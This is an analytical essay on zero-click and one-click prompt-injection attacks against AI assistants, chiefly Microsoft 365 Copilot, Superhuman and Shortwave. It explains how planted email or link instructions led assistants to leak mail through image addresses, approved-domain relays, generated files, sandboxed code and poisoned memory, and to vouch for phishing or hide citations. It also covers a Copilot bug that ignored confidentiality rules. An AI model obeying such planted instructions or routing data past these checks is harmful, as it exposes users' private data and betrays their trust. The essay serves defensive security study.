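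No safeguard covered this step, because Copilot checks permissions when it fetches a file and had already fetched everything. Ravia proposes the name *LLM scope violation* for cases where an attacker's instructions, arriving in untrusted input, make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares this to the misuse of a "suid" program on a Unix computer, which runs with the rights of the account that owns it, whoever starts it. For instance, an ordinary user cannot edit the system's password file but can start a program that has the right to change that user's own entry. If the program has a flaw, the user may be able to make it change or reveal something else. The outside email corresponds to the user with few rights, and the language model to the program with many.

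The comparison correctly identifies the problem as a confused deputy, but it fits less well in the details. A suid program can check which Unix user started it, so a careful programmer can make it refuse certain requests from certain users. With EchoLeak, the employee started the call, and Copilot recorded that accurately. The attacker had only written one of the documents. A suid program also has to request each file from the operating system, which can refuse, whereas a language model can use a sentence already in its context without such a request.

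The definition also has a problem. A model's reply depends on its whole context, so in a loose sense the model attends to internal data whenever an outside email is present. Ravia says an outside email should not be able to relate to privileged data. Taken literally, this would stop the clerk from asking whether invoice 4417 matches the firm's purchase order, because the model has to compare the supplier's email with an internal file to answer. The clerk has consented to that comparison, but the consent is expressed in the same context as the attacker's text, and the model is the part of the system least able to tell the two apart.

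Ravia defends the new term by analogy with stack overflows, which are one type of memory error. Once programmers had singled out that type, they could design a specific defence, the stack canary, a known value placed in memory that a program checks for damage before it continues. The argument for narrower names is reasonable, but a canary works because an overflow has to overwrite a particular place in memory. Ravia's equivalent is an outside email that refers to information beyond itself, and many legitimate emails do that ("as in the contract we sent you"). Aim was also selling a guardrail built on the idea. The term is most useful for describing a combination that a host application can recognise without judging whether the text is malicious: outside text and internal data in one context, with an answer that is about to go somewhere.

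### How the answer carried the data out

Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary punctuation to mark headings, links and images. The host converts the Markdown into a formatted page. A link has visible words and a web address, and the address can contain extra text after the name of the site. If the model writes a password there, anyone who follows the link sends it to the site's server, where the site's owner can read it in the log.

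Microsoft had anticipated this and removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. But a Markdown link can be written in two ways. The address can come directly after the visible words, or a label can take its place, with a separate line giving the address for that label. Microsoft's filter caught only the first form, while the program that displayed the answer rendered both, so a link that the model wrote with a label got past the filter and appeared in the answer.

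Unlike the classifier's failure, the link filter's is a kind that software engineers know how to fix. Markdown has a limited set of rules, and a filter that interprets an answer with the same code as the display will find the same links. The official record of the flaw, as reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, classes it as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. This describes the link filter's failure accurately but hardly fits the classifier's, since the email needed no special characters to pass.

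A link still has to be clicked, so the team turned to images, which a browser requests automatically when it displays the page. Markdown images can use the same labelled form, and the filter missed them as well. The request contains the full address, including anything the model has added to it, so the data is stolen once the request arrives, even if no image comes back. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would see at most a broken image.

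#### The list of approved sites

Another safeguard was Copilot's *content security policy*, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser along with a page. These rules can include a list of sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's site was not on Copilot's list, so the browser refused to request the image. The browser only compares the address with the list, so the wording of the email has no effect on this check.

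Ravia prints the list that applied to images. It has 29 distinct entries, nearly all for Microsoft's own services, and several cover every site under a domain. The team searched the list for a service that would fetch an address on someone else's behalf. Many web services do this for good reasons, such as a chat program that may fetch a page to show a preview.

Such a service can act as a relay. The image address points to the approved service, so the browser allows the request. That address contains a second one, which tells the service what to fetch and includes the stolen data. The service then contacts the attacker's server from Microsoft's computers. The browser's policy can't block this because it applies only to the browser.

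The team found a relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, where the attacker could set up a site under the same approved domain as everyone else's. That route required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams service worked without one, which made the whole chain zero-click. Reddy and Gujral classify this step as server-side request forgery, a long-established web flaw in which an outsider gets a server to make a request for them.

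A list of approved domains controls which server the browser contacts, but not where that server sends the data next. It can stop a leak only if no service under any approved domain will fetch an address supplied by a stranger. Copilot's developers would have had to know this about services that other Microsoft teams built for purposes unrelated to Copilot.

#### The missing citation

Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, and a citation of an unfamiliar email might have made the employee suspicious. In the email, the attacker asked the reader not to refer to it, giving compliance as the reason, and Copilot left it out of the citations. This weakness arises from letting the model choose what to cite. The host application puts the documents in the context, so it could list them all without relying on the model.

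### How new EchoLeak was

Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application and the first practical attack on such an application that criminals could have used. But on the day of the disclosure, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which planted instructions make a model put private data into a Markdown link. Such attacks are possible whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of several Copilot flaws, also traces data theft through images back to Bing Chat.

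Both views are defensible because they concern different parts of the chain. The image trick was old and already known, which is why Microsoft had a link filter. Ravia's more careful claim is that earlier demonstrations either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or tightly limited what an attacker could take. Even if none of its techniques was original, EchoLeak is worth taking seriously because it had neither restriction and worked against a widely sold product with four separate safeguards.

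### ReLeak: three more ways out

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's research team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team published ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the team used AI agents to generate malicious prompts and test them against Copilot.

The three attacks differed in how the data got out, but all began much as EchoLeak had. An email arrived from outside, Copilot read it while answering a normal request, and the classifiers did not stop it. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot could be misled by instructions that resembled legitimate requests, although it did not carry out blunt commands.

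| Exit route | Identifier | What contacted the attacker's server | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer | CVE-2026-124115 | Bing, according to most accounts | 15 November |
| Document created by Copilot | CVE-2026-124132 | A Microsoft service that processes saved files | 11 November |
| Code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | Python code that Copilot ran | 17 September |

The image route repeats the last steps of EchoLeak. Copilot placed confidential data in the address of an image, the browser loaded the image, and an approved Microsoft service forwarded the request. Press accounts disagree about which service. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, names Teams, while Infosecurity Magazine, Punto Informatico and Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, name Bing. Bing is much more likely,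 because Teams was the relay in EchoLeak and a reporter could easily confuse the two cases. Bing had also been the relay a few months earlier in SearchLeak, an attack that began with a link containing a prompt. Taler (2026) described that attack in June in *SearchLeak*.

If the service was Bing, that is awkward for Microsoft, because Bing's domain was already on the approved list that Ravia printed in 2025. Microsoft patched SearchLeak in June 2026, and Cato's reports on ReLeak began on 29 July. Perhaps Microsoft had closed one of Bing's fetching services and Cato found another, or perhaps the June patch fixed a different step in the attack. Either way, the approved list still included a service that would pass data to an outsider.

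In the document route, Copilot wrote the confidential data into a link inside a file and saved the file to the organisation's storage. A background service later processed the file and followed the link. The team reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico reports that the service could follow the link even after the chat had ended.

The two checks meant to stop data from leaving in EchoLeak do not apply well here. A filter on Copilot's displayed answer does not necessarily examine a file that Copilot creates, and a content security policy restricts only the browser, whereas Microsoft's servers, not the employee's browser, made this request. To block this route, every Microsoft service that opens files, including those otherwise unrelated to AI, has to treat an address in a generated file as possibly chosen by an outsider.

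The most direct route was through the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run Python code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The code runs inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what it can do. According to Microsoft's documentation, as reported by Punto Informatico, the sandbox blocks outgoing network traffic. Cato's researchers found ways round the block, and the code sent the data straight to an outside server. Code can also send far more data than a web address, which can hold a password or a few paragraphs but not a large file.

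Other researchers were testing Copilot's sandbox at about the same time. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), published on 6 August by the security company Rubrik, describes an attack that starts when a user asks Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker then gains a live channel into the conversation and can send prompts, read the replies and decide what to ask next. It is unclear whether Lahav and Cato exploited the same weakness. ChatMate removes one limit of EchoLeak, whose attacker had to write every instruction in advance without knowing what the context would contain.

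### Patches and known harm

Cato reported the three flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft therefore took four to just over seven weeks to patch the code interpreter, and about 12 to 16 weeks to patch the other two. Patching EchoLeak had taken about four months. Microsoft again made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Only the code-interpreter flaw had a full public record when Cato published. Its severity score is 8.6 out of 10, which is high on the standard scale. Infosecurity Magazine also calls it high, but Faisal calls it critical, possibly because Microsoft assigns its own rating as well. The three routes worked independently. An attacker could in principle have combined them as backups for one another, but Cato did not demonstrate this.

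Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, but this is only partly reassuring. Victims of any of the four attacks would have noticed little or nothing, and the companies most likely to detect a theft are those that can examine the requests leaving Microsoft's own services. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is therefore stronger evidence than an absence of complaints would be. Cato's statement about ReLeak is weaker evidence than Microsoft's because Cato cannot see those requests.

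### Cato's verdict and Microsoft's defences

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They acknowledged that Microsoft's defences had evolved, but so had Copilot, and each new capability had created another way to exploit the same weakness.

Microsoft has never promised to stop every injection. Its 2025 account of how it defends its products describes probabilistic layers, which it expects to fail sometimes, and deterministic ones behind them. The probabilistic layers are carefully written developer instructions, the marking of outside text, and classifiers. The deterministic layers should hold even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions. They include blocking known techniques for getting data out and asking for the user's approval before some actions.

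By that standard, the classifiers' failure in ReLeak is disappointing but not surprising. It matters more that Cato got past the approved-site list and the network block behind the classifiers, because those defenses should work no matter how cleverly someone words an email. The document route went through a service where Microsoft had apparently placed no effective barrier.

Microsoft made changes between the two disclosures. Reddy and Gujral report that it began removing labelled links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that its patches reportedly included options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. A press article reposted by SoylentNews in June 2026 describes a further guardrail, which wraps Copilot's output so that the browser treats it as plain text instead of loading what it contains. These measures would have made the original EchoLeak email useless.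 But they were aimed mainly at the route EchoLeak had taken, through links and images in a displayed answer, and two of Cato's three new routes did not use the displayed answer. The HTML preview feature that Embrace The Red describes was another route, with its own identifier, CVE-2026-24299.

Cato's three successful attacks are limited evidence of whether Copilot has become more secure. Press accounts don't include the number of failed attempts. A team that searches with AI agents will probably find more attacks than one that searches by hand, even if the product has become harder to attack. Copilot had also gained more features for the team to search. The effort needed for each attack would be a better measure than the number of attacks, but the only figure available is the three months that EchoLeak took. Cato also sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest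 in a harsh assessment.

Even so, the verdict seems right about the weakness that all four attacks share. In December 2026, as in January 2025, a stranger's email could enter the same context as confidential files, and polite, businesslike wording could get instructions past the classifiers. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating the two more strictly, for instance by wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model never to follow commands inside them, and suggest that a hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak. Tags alone would separate them only weakly. Ye and colleagues found that the wording of a text can influence a model more than its label does, and delimiters barely reduced the success of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested.

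The route by which data escaped did change. In 2025 the data left through the employee's browser, so Microsoft could concentrate its checks on one page. By 2026 it could also leave through a file service or through code running on a server. Each patch closes one route, and somebody has to find the next one before an attacker does. Microsoft's optional control over external mail applies to incoming messages instead. It would have stopped EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks if the emails came from domains that the organisation did not trust, but it would not stop a malicious document that an employee had already saved to the firm's own files.

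## SearchLeak: a web link that writes the request to the assistant

With EchoLeak and ReLeak, the attacker had to wait for an employee to ask Copilot something. SearchLeak, which Taler of the data security company Varonis described on 15 June 2026, removed that wait because the attacker also wrote the question and put it in a web link for the employee to click.

### One click in place of a typed request

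Many websites let a link carry search terms in its address, in a named value, or parameter, often called "q". Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches an organisation's mail, meetings and files, accepted the same parameter. A conventional search engine only looks for the words it receives, but Copilot passed them to a language model, which could also follow them as instructions.

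Taler's link contained an instruction for Copilot to find an email the employee had received and put its subject line in the address of an image. When the employee clicked the link, the page opened in a browser that was already signed in, and Copilot followed the instruction with the employee's permissions. The browser then requested the image from Bing, an approved service that relayed the subject line to the attacker's server. The employee typed nothing and saw at most a brief delay and an odd answer.

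Subject lines often contain login codes, which can stay valid for several minutes. Taler's published example took only a subject line, but an attacker could have used the same kind of link to request calendar entries or stored files, which Copilot could also search. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so it would have passed a filter that screens links by domain and looked safe to an employee who checked the address before clicking.

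### The resemblance to request forgery

A similar attack on websites is called *cross-site request forgery*. After someone logs in to a website, the browser stores a small piece of data called a cookie and returns it with later requests to that site. Browsers traditionally did this even when a page on another site had caused the request. A malicious page could therefore submit a hidden form to a visitor's bank, ordering a transfer. If the visitor was logged in, the bank would use the cookie to identify the customer, without checking whether the customer meant to send the order.

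With SearchLeak, Microsoft made the same mistake of treating a valid session as proof that the employee had written the request. Another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-48561, is even closer to the classic attack. According to Notebookcheck, merely visiting a malicious website could make Microsoft's Edge browser for Android send prompts to Copilot, and the component that received them neither asked for confirmation nor checked their origin. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2026, and NIST's *CVE-2026-48561* (2026) lists the iOS version as affected too.

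A forged prompt gives the attacker more freedom than a forged form. The form can trigger only an action that the site already offers, and browsers normally stop the attacker's page from reading the reply. With a prompt, the attacker can request anything the assistant is able to do, including sending the reply somewhere. This undermines the common rule of thumb that requests that change something need protection and searches don't.

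The usual defences also work poorly here. Modern browsers withhold cookies from many requests that other sites cause, but they generally still send them when a person follows a link, because otherwise the person would arrive signed out. Sites also put a secret value in their own forms, which an outsider's form will lack. Microsoft could not simply require such a value for search links, because they are supposed to work from anywhere.

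### Why filters for untrusted content did not help

In the formula x = i + r + d, SearchLeak's instructions arrived in r, the user's request, whereas EchoLeak's arrived in d, the data. Classifiers for retrieved email, marking outside text, and Microsoft's optional control over external mail all deal with d. They could have worked perfectly without affecting SearchLeak, because the email it retrieved was genuine and harmless.

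Even a model without the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured would have followed the instructions in Taler's link, because the software had labelled the link's text as the user's.

A filter could also examine the request, but little would distinguish it from ordinary use, since people use Enterprise Search to find an email and get a detail from it. The image markup in Taler's example was unusual, and Taler advises security teams to look for such markup in Copilot links. An attacker could try to avoid that check by describing the image in words.

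Some safeguards even give the user's words extra authority. Willison (2026) describes one in Anthropic's assistant Claude, whose web-fetching tool opens only addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned. This helps block an address planted in an email. But if a link supplies the prompt, any address in that prompt would presumably count as one the user entered.

### An answer displayed before the check

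Microsoft had a safeguard for the image, the wrapper that makes a browser treat Copilot's answer as plain text. But Copilot streams its answers, sending each piece to the browser as the model generates it, and the wrapper was added only once the answer was complete. By then the browser had already processed the image markup and requested the image. This is a *race condition*, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

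Unlike EchoLeak's link filter, this safeguard would have handled the markup correctly, but it ran too late. In general, a host must check output before passing it to any component that can act on it. If that component acts on fragments, checking the finished answer is too late. Taler therefore recommends making output safe at the moment of display.

The host can still stream the response by inserting every fragment as plain text and using its own code to add the few kinds of formatting it allows, such as bold type and lists. If it also allows links or images, it has to hold each one back until the whole address has arrived, because it cannot check a partial address.

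Other checks need the complete answer, such as a check on whether several harmless sentences together reveal a confidential plan. The host must then either make the user wait or show text it may have to withdraw. Withdrawing text may be acceptable if only the signed-in user has seen it, but the host cannot take back a network request or a tool call.

### Critical, 6.5 or 7.5

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, rates SearchLeak critical on Microsoft's own scale but medium on the standard one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), with a score of 6.5 out of 10. It reports no exploitation and states that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its servers.

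The US National Vulnerability Database gave a higher score of 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) and vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026). The change log in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) contains Microsoft's assessment of 4 June and another added on 8 June. Both describe an easy attack over a network that needs no account and exposes data without altering it. They differ in one entry, which is whether the attack needs a user to take part. Microsoft's assessment lists this as required, and the later one does not. The CVSS formula multiplies its measure of how easy an attack is by 0.62 if user interaction is required and by 0.85 if it is not, which fully accounts for the gap in scores.

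The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes the higher figure and says the database's entry also showed 6.5. The change log makes that unlikely. The reporter may have read Microsoft's score, which database entries can display beside the database's own.

Microsoft's assumption fits the attack better, since nothing happens until somebody clicks the link. A rating that assumes no interaction would suit EchoLeak. However, CVSS records only whether the victim must act, not how easily an attacker can get them to, and people who use Microsoft 365 at work routinely click genuine Microsoft links.

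### Did the pattern return after fixes?

Varonis found two similar flaws in consumer Copilot, the version for personal accounts. It reported both to Microsoft in 2025 and published them in 2026. The exact dates for Reprompt come from BeyondMachines.

| Flaw | Product | Reported | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Consumer Copilot | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | January 2026 |
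| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Enterprise Search | No date given | By 4 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 |

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a link whose prompt ran in Copilot as though the user had typed it and pressed Enter. A safeguard removed sensitive data from the web addresses Copilot was about to fetch, but only on the first attempt, so the researchers had Copilot perform each step twice, and the second request sent the data to their server. The server's replies then gave Copilot further instructions, so nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker would eventually ask for. The theft continued after the victim closed the tab.

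In Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the "q" parameter only filled in the text box, but a second, undocumented parameter submitted the prompt. The researchers discovered the second parameter by repeatedly asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically. The link they built from its answers worked, although models often describe their own software incorrectly. Copilot then read data from connected services, such as Gmail, and sent it out by fetching a web address that contained the data. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026) lists Microsoft's severity score as 8.8, with user interaction required.

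Microsoft's January patch for Reprompt left another way for a link to run a prompt, CoSnitch, which Microsoft did not close until August. Varonis had reported CoSnitch before the January patch, so it was not a way around a finished fix. SearchLeak exploits the same weakness in a second product. Varonis had said that Reprompt did not affect enterprise customers, and its researchers were surprised that a link could also run a prompt in Enterprise Search. Without a date for that discovery, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether it came before or after the January patch.

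Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports the same pattern outside Microsoft, in Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian that can search Jira, Slack and many other services. Rovo gave no warning, asked for no confirmation and did not label the session as started by a link. An attacker didn't need to know the victim's organisation, because Atlassian filled in the user's default one when the link left it blank. Varonis also credits earlier research on prompts in links to ChatGPT and Perplexity. Many companies have probably repeated the mistake because they copied a convention from search engines, where it had been fairly safe.

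### Four remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to let a link fill in the prompt but leave the user to send it. Anthropic chose this for Claude Desktop after researchers found that a link could make the program submit a prompt at once. *PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026) made the finding public in July. With this remedy, the user has to press one extra key, and links can no longer start routine tasks by themselves, such as when a button on a company's intranet asks for the day's meetings.

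Filling in the prompt and waiting for the user to press Enter protects only people who can see the whole prompt. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) showed in March that Claude's web version already waited for Enter, but its text box hid instructions placed inside HTML tags. A user who saw only a harmless request would send the hidden instructions along with it. Anthropic fixed this too. A host that fills in prompts should show the complete text as plain characters, though some people will still press Enter without reading it.

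A confirmation message can show the user that an outside link wrote the request, which the text box does not show. Luz suggests requiring approval before the assistant uses any tool in response to a conversation's first prompt. The approval step interrupts people who followed a legitimate link, and those who see the message every day may come to approve requests automatically.

Asking users to approve an action can also fail to protect them when they have a good reason to say yes. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes a link whose prompt asked for a harmless picture and also gave Claude a standing instruction to follow later. When the user later asked Claude to write a program, Claude added code that connected to the attacker's computer. The permission message for writing the file was no surprise, because the user had requested the file.

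Authenticating the caller would let trusted links keep running automatically. The host could sign the links it creates with a code computed from the exact prompt and a secret key, and fill in the prompt from any other link without running it. Changing a word of the prompt would invalidate the signature. The signature should also specify the intended user or organisation, or an attacker could create a signed link in their own account and send it to someone else. Other developers would have to register with the host, and users' handmade links and bookmarks would no longer run automatically.

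Checking only which site a link came from is a weaker defense. Luz found that Anthropic's site would redirect visitors to any address, so an outsider's link could start at a trusted domain.

The remaining option is to give fewer rights to a session that starts from a link. Enterprise Search needs access to mail and files to be useful, so its host would do better to block the ways data can leave the session, by showing answers as plain text and disabling web requests. Users would lose images, clickable sources and web lookups until they started a new conversation. The host has to block every route out. In Luz's March test, Claude could not use its web-fetching tool in the first exchange, and its code sandbox could contact only a few approved services. One of these was Anthropic's file storage, and Claude uploaded a private conversation there using the attacker's account key.

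These limits have to last for the whole conversation, because the link's text stays in the context after the user types something new. They should also cover saved memory. In a separate part of the CoSnitch research, a web page planted an instruction in Copilot's long-term memory when Copilot summarised the page. The instruction would affect every later conversation until the user deleted it.

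## Which mail an assistant may read when asked for a summary

An assistant that answers questions about a mailbox needs permission to read mail, and developers usually request that permission once, for the whole mailbox. Most user requests involve far fewer messages. A clerk who wants a summary of invoice 4417 needs one email, and a clerk catching up after lunch may need a dozen. The assistant can still read all the other messages, so anyone who can plant an instruction in its context could gain access to them.

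### Superhuman AI and the last hour's mail

Superhuman is an email client that the writing-software company Grammarly acquired in 2025. On 12 January 2026, the security company PromptArmor published *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, which describes an attack on the client's built-in assistant.

The testers asked the assistant to summarise the last hour's mail. It searched the mailbox and added the results to its context, including an unopened message in which an outsider had planted instructions. The testers had written these in white text on a white background, but visible text would also have worked because the user didn't have to open the message. Under the pretext of collecting feedback on the search, the instructions led the assistant to copy the other emails into the address of a web form and present that address as an image. When the browser requested the image, it submitted the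 form. One answer could carry the full text of several emails, including financial, legal and medical information, or parts of more than 40.

Superhuman, like Copilot, had a content security policy, which would have blocked an image from the attacker's own site. But the policy allowed images from the Google Docs domain, which also hosts Google Forms. Anyone can create a Google form, and the form accepts answers written into its URL. EchoLeak had needed an approved service that would forward data to the attacker's server. In Superhuman's case, Google Forms stored the data itself, and the attacker read it as an ordinary form response.

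Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, calls the policy's rule the root cause. By convention, the kind of request a browser uses to load an image should only retrieve data, so a developer could reasonably have assumed that loading an image from Google would not store anything. Google Forms breaks the convention by saving what the request contains. But the rule explains only one of the two ways the mail could get out, and a perfect list of image sites would have left the other open. The assistant could also open web pages to answer questions about current events, and it would open any address, including one that ended in the text of the user's mail.

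A summary of the last hour's mail requires all of that hour's mail, so limiting the assistant to the messages it needed would not have prevented PromptArmor's demonstration. It would only have stopped an attacker from reaching older mail. The task did not require remote images or access to arbitrary web pages, but the assistant had both while it had access to the user's mail.

Two related products had a similar image flaw but differed in what they could read. Grammarly's document assistant appeared to process only the open document and the user's questions, so PromptArmor thought it unlikely to handle sensitive data and an attacker's text together. Superhuman Go, an assistant that works alongside the browser, could read the current web page and search connected accounts such as Gmail and Outlook. When a user asked for help with a page of bad reviews, text planted on that page made the assistant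 send out financial figures from an email.

PromptArmor reported the first flaws on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday, released a first patch on Tuesday and extended the fixes to other parts of its products by 18 December. It patched further flaws on 11 January. PromptArmor ranks this response among the best it has seen to an AI vulnerability. It does not describe what the patches changed, so the assistant may now read less mail, or it may read as much as before but have fewer ways to send data out.

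Three months later, an attack using a web form worked again, this time on another company's product. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a user who asked Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, to sort through some emails. One of the emails made Codex submit the others to an attacker's Google form. Codex did not display the emails while it reviewed them, so the user could not notice the hostile one. PromptArmor reported the flaw in April 2026, and OpenAI has fixed it.

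### Shortwave: reading mail and acting on it

Shortwave is an email client that adds a chat assistant to a Gmail account. The assistant had more functions than it needed to summarize mail. In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, published on 2 September 2025, Heinzelmann and Port of the security company ERNW worked out what an outsider could do with each function.

They began by getting the assistant to reveal its developer instructions, the data it received and the functions it could call. Every call included the date, account details and any "memories" the assistant had saved about the user. If an email thread was open, the call also included its sender, date and subject. The assistant could search the mailbox, save new memories and, in some circumstances, open web pages.

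The researchers then emailed the test account from outside. Several techniques that had worked on other models failed, but a plain request that any AI summarising the email include the word "duck" succeeded. They built on this to develop seven attacks. The last two adapted the earlier ones to buttons that process many emails at once.

| Attack | What the assistant read | What it did | What the user had to do |
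|---|---|---|---|
| List the functions | Its own function descriptions | Printed them in the summary | Ask for a summary |
| Defend a phishing email | The phishing email | Vouched for it and disguised its link | Ask about the email, then click |
| Advertise | The attacker's email | Saved a memory that added an advert to later answers | Ask for a summary |
| Steal an email | Another message, found by searching | Put the message's text into a link | Ask for a summary, then click |
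| Keep control | The attacker's web page, in each new conversation | Followed whatever instructions the page then held | Ask for one summary, with web browsing enabled |
| Find urgent emails | Messages selected from the inbox | Sent out an email's text by opening a web page | Click the button, with web browsing enabled |
| Organise the inbox | Messages selected from the inbox | Created a false to-do item and saved a memory | Click the button |

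The phishing and advertising attacks would have worked in a mailbox with nothing worth stealing, because they needed only the assistant's ability to address the user and, for the advert, its memory. Stealing an email depended on a search unrelated to the user's request. In the last two attacks, the user did not have to select the hostile message, because the button's own search brought it into the context.

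Opening a web page does not fit neatly into either column, because the function is meant for reading but the address it requests can carry private data out. Perhaps for this reason, Shortwave did not let its assistant open web pages during an email summary. Heinzelmann and Port got round the restriction by having the assistant save the attacker's instructions as a memory during the summary. In a later conversation, the assistant could open web pages and treated the memory as the user's own wish.

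Some conditions made the attacks harder. The email had to get past Gmail's spam filter. Web browsing was off by default, and when it was on, the assistant asked for confirmation before opening each page unless the user had told it to stop asking. The researchers thought that many people would enable browsing and dismiss the confirmations, but they had no data on this. They also warn that the same planted text may work one time and fail the next, and they give no success rates. Shortwave did not display images in its answers, so without web browsing, stealing an email required the user to click.

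Shortwave confirmed the findings and had made several changes by mid-August, less than four weeks after the report. It now shows users exactly what the assistant has saved to memory, and it displays a warning and the full address before opening a link. Its developer instructions now warn the model about hidden instructions in outside content. Shortwave also restricted web browsing to paying customers, which reduces the number of people at risk but does not protect those customers. The researchers did not retest web browsing, and Shortwave was still considering their suggestions for it when they published. Most of these changes give the user a better chance of noticing an attack, but none stops the assistant from searching the whole mailbox while it summarises a stranger's email.

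### Labelled mail that Copilot summarised anyway

Organisations sometimes want to stop an assistant from reading mail that its user is allowed to read. In Microsoft 365 they can do this with *sensitivity labels*, classifications such as "Public" or "Confidential" that stay attached to an email or file and that other software can check.

A label alone does not stop Copilot from reading a file or email. Bertram (2026) warns administrators in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that a file can carry a "Highly Confidential" label without any rule that makes Copilot respect it. The organisation can restrict the usage rights that come with the label, or it can write a data loss prevention rule, which consists of a condition and an action. For example, if an email carries the label "Confidential", the rule can block Copilot from processing its contents. The email may still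 appear among the sources of an answer, so the user can learn that it exists and open it in the usual way.

These rules have gaps even when they work. According to Microsoft, they cover emails sent since the start of 2025 but not calendar invitations, and they do not scan files that a user uploads with a prompt. They were also fairly new for email, since Microsoft (2025) scheduled the general release for August of that year.

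On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails despite a rule against it. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office365ITPros, 2026) quotes the 3 February advisory for the incident, CW1226324, in which Microsoft attributed the problem to a code fault that let Copilot pick up messages labelled confidential from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a fix in stages.

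The article's author tested the rule after the fix by sending a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The author points out that Microsoft could easily have run the same test before release, since confidential emails normally end up in the sender's Sent Items. He also asked Microsoft whether the fault had existed from the start or had come with a later change. Knutsson noted for Fox News that Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the fault affected.

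### What Microsoft's reply leaves open

A Microsoft spokesperson said that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. The spokesperson said the user had written the affected messages.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Copilot showed one employee another's confidential drafts, which would have been much more serious. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent messages presumably include earlier emails from other people in the same thread. Describing the messages as the user's own is therefore a little too narrow, but the user would normally have been entitled to read those earlier emails too.

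Microsoft's reply does not address the rule that failed. Copilot can open only what its user may open, so a rule that excludes labelled mail only ever applies to mail the user is already authorised to see. The reply would still have been true if the rule had failed for every folder and label.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* similarly objects that the dispute was about what the AI was authorised to process. An organisation may have good reasons to distinguish between an employee and a program that works for the employee. Microsoft gives the example of a company that wants to keep personal data covered by European privacy law out of Copilot's summaries. A law firm might have promised a client that no AI service would process the client's papers. The distinction also helps security, because instructions planted in the context cannot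 reach a confidential draft that never enters it. While the fault lasted, such a draft could have ended up in the context alongside a stranger's email, although no account of the incident reports a theft.

The spokesperson also said that Microsoft's access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". This appears to be correct for the access controls. The policies were intact only in the sense that nobody had changed their settings, since Copilot had stopped applying them to two folders. Microsoft conceded that Copilot had not behaved as intended, but did not say in its reply which messages Copilot had processed or whether any copies remained, which an affected law firm would need to know.

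Even a rule that works perfectly covers only messages that somebody has labelled. WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a further control for Copilot Cowork, its agent for longer tasks. The control would exclude files and emails that Microsoft's software has already classified as sensitive, even if they have no label. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027.

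### The lethal trifecta and the limits of the idea

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) turned the combination he had seen in EchoLeak into a general test for data theft. A system that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally is dangerous however good its model is, and removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

An assistant with access to a mailbox starts with two of the three, because the mailbox holds private data and anyone can send email to it.

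| Product | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to communicate outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Emails found by searching the mailbox | Any incoming email | Images from the Google Docs domain; any web page |
| Shortwave | Emails found by searching the mailbox | Any incoming email that passed the spam filter | Links, if the user clicked; web pages, if the user had enabled browsing |
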